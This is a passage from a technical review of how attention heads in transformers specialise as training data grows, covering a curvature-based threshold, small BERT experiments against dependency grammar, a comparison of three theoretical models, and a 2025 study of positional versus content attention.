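Heads in real transformers often specialise suddenly during training, and Catteau and colleagues relate this to the thresholds in their model. Suppose all weights start near zero in the second version of the task. Let C be the steepest downward curvature of the expected error there, which is in the direction of the strongest feature.

- With a fixed training set and a ridge penalty λ, moving away from zero pays once αC exceeds λ. The threshold is therefore α = λ/C.
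- With a constant supply of fresh examples and no penalty, a small overlap grows like exp(Cτ), where τ is the training time. The time until it becomes sizeable is proportional to 1/C.

The curvature thus determines both the amount of data and the time. The first formula holds when α and λ are both large, so that the layer does not fit noise. In a simulation with λ = 3 and d = 5,000, both changes occurred close to the predicted values. Catteau and colleagues expect weaker regularisation to change the numbers but not the mechanism.

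This link covers only the first specialisation and would not apply to a jump such as the one at α_c. At α_c, the old minimum is still stable when the other minimum becomes lower, so the old minimum's local curvature does not determine the threshold.

### Small BERT models on data sets of different sizes

BERT is a transformer that learns to predict hidden words in a text. Earlier research had found that some of its heads suddenly begin to follow grammatical relations during training. Catteau and colleagues asked whether this also depends on the size of the training set.

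The experiments used a small BERT with four layers of eight heads, trained from scratch on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences from books and Wikipedia. Each sequence had 128 tokens. Each set size had five runs, which differed in their initial weights and order of examples. Every run had 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, or about 2,560 passes through the smallest set and 43 through the largest. The hidden words stayed the same in every pass, so that repetition would not create new examples. The analysis used the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on held-out text.

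To measure how well attention matches grammar, they used 1,000 newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the word that each word depends on. In "the old dog barked", for example, "the" and "old" depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked". For each word, a head's prediction is the word that receives the most attention from it or gives the most attention to it. The score is the share of correct predictions by the best head.

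The score rises sharply and the learning curves change abruptly over the same limited range of training set sizes, within the 1,000 to 60,000 sequences tested. Catteau and colleagues plot this range but do not state its limits. In separate, longer runs with 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, the small training sets led to early overfitting, and only large enough sets produced the sudden drop in loss that accompanies the grammatical heads.

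Training ran for the same number of steps at every dataset size, so longer training cannot explain the rise. The rise also appeared at four learning rates, although the number of sequences needed depended on the rate. This is a weakness, because a threshold in the best fit should not depend on how the fit is found. The curves use the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which came before training reached a minimum of the training loss, so they describe a particular training procedure.

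The plots show BERT's curves beside those from the first version of the multi-head task, and the shapes are similar. But a smooth function can rise just as steeply in a network of fixed size. Evidence for a phase transition would have to show the rise becoming sharper as the model grows, and Catteau and colleagues trained only one size of model. Their scoring rule may also exaggerate the steepness, because a small change in attention can alter which word ranks first. The rule cannot cause the change in the loss, however, so it does not fully explain the effect. Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that finite experiments cannot establish a phase transition, but they think these results strongly suggest one.

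The scores for the four most common grammatical relations all rise at about the same number of sequences, which does not match the cascade. These relations may be about equally easy to learn, or BERT may learn them together. A cascade appeared in another experiment, in which a transformer predicted the next token of an artificial sequence from three groups of earlier positions. As the training set grew, the trained model began to use the most informative group first and then the others.

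The BERT score also cannot distinguish positional from semantic attention. "The" usually comes just before the noun it depends on, so a head that always attends to the next word would get many of these relations right. The experiment therefore does not test the switch that Cui and colleagues found between the two mechanisms.

### The three models compared

| | Cui and colleagues | Lavie and colleagues | Catteau and colleagues |
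|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mix two tokens partly by position and partly by content | Copy the previous token | Find the one informative token |
| What competes | Positional and semantic attention | Uniform attention and copying | Similar heads and specialised heads |
| Control parameter | α = n/d | Number of sequences n, relative to L ln² L for softmax | α = n/d |
| Type of transition | Jump | Jump with softmax; continuous, then a crossover, with linear attention | Continuous |
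| Does training from random weights reach the predicted minimum? | Not reliably | In all softmax runs, but only some linear ones | Yes, in the settings tested |
| Assumed, not proved | Replica symmetry, or convergence of message passing; no third solution is better | Two patterns describe the attention matrix; an average over all sequences can replace the training set | Replica symmetry |

The 2024 model is not the only one with a threshold in the amount of data, but it is the only one of these three that contrasts attention by position with attention by content. Copying the previous token and attending uniformly are both positional rules. In the multi-head task, every head attends by content both before and after it specialises.

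Unlike these three, *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies position against content, but with a different control parameter. In its task, a trigger token appears twice, and the layer has to predict the token that followed it the first time. In the training sequences, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. The layer can therefore find the answer by position, halfway along the sequence, or by content, as the token that followed the first trigger. Both rules are perfect on the training data, but only the content rule still works when the two numbers differ.

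Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of filler lengths determines which rule the layer learns. To measure this variety, they divide the frequency of each length by the length and take the largest result as a share of the total. The share is 1 if all sequences have the same filler length, and about 0.14 if the lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. The layer learns the content rule when the share is well below one over the number of possible triggers. If the share is well above that value, the layer relies on position and fails on some new sequences.

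Examples with different filler lengths strengthen separate positional associations, but they all strengthen the same association with a given trigger. Adding triggers weakens the content signal because it is divided among them. The proof covers one large gradient step on the value weights and one on the score weights, both starting from zero, in a layer whose input includes each token's predecessor. It leaves a gap between the two bounds, so it does not show that the change is sharp.

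Even an unlimited number of sequences with the same narrow range of filler lengths would not switch the layer from attending by position to attending by content. In the 2024 model, by contrast, more sequences of the same kind are enough to change the best fit.
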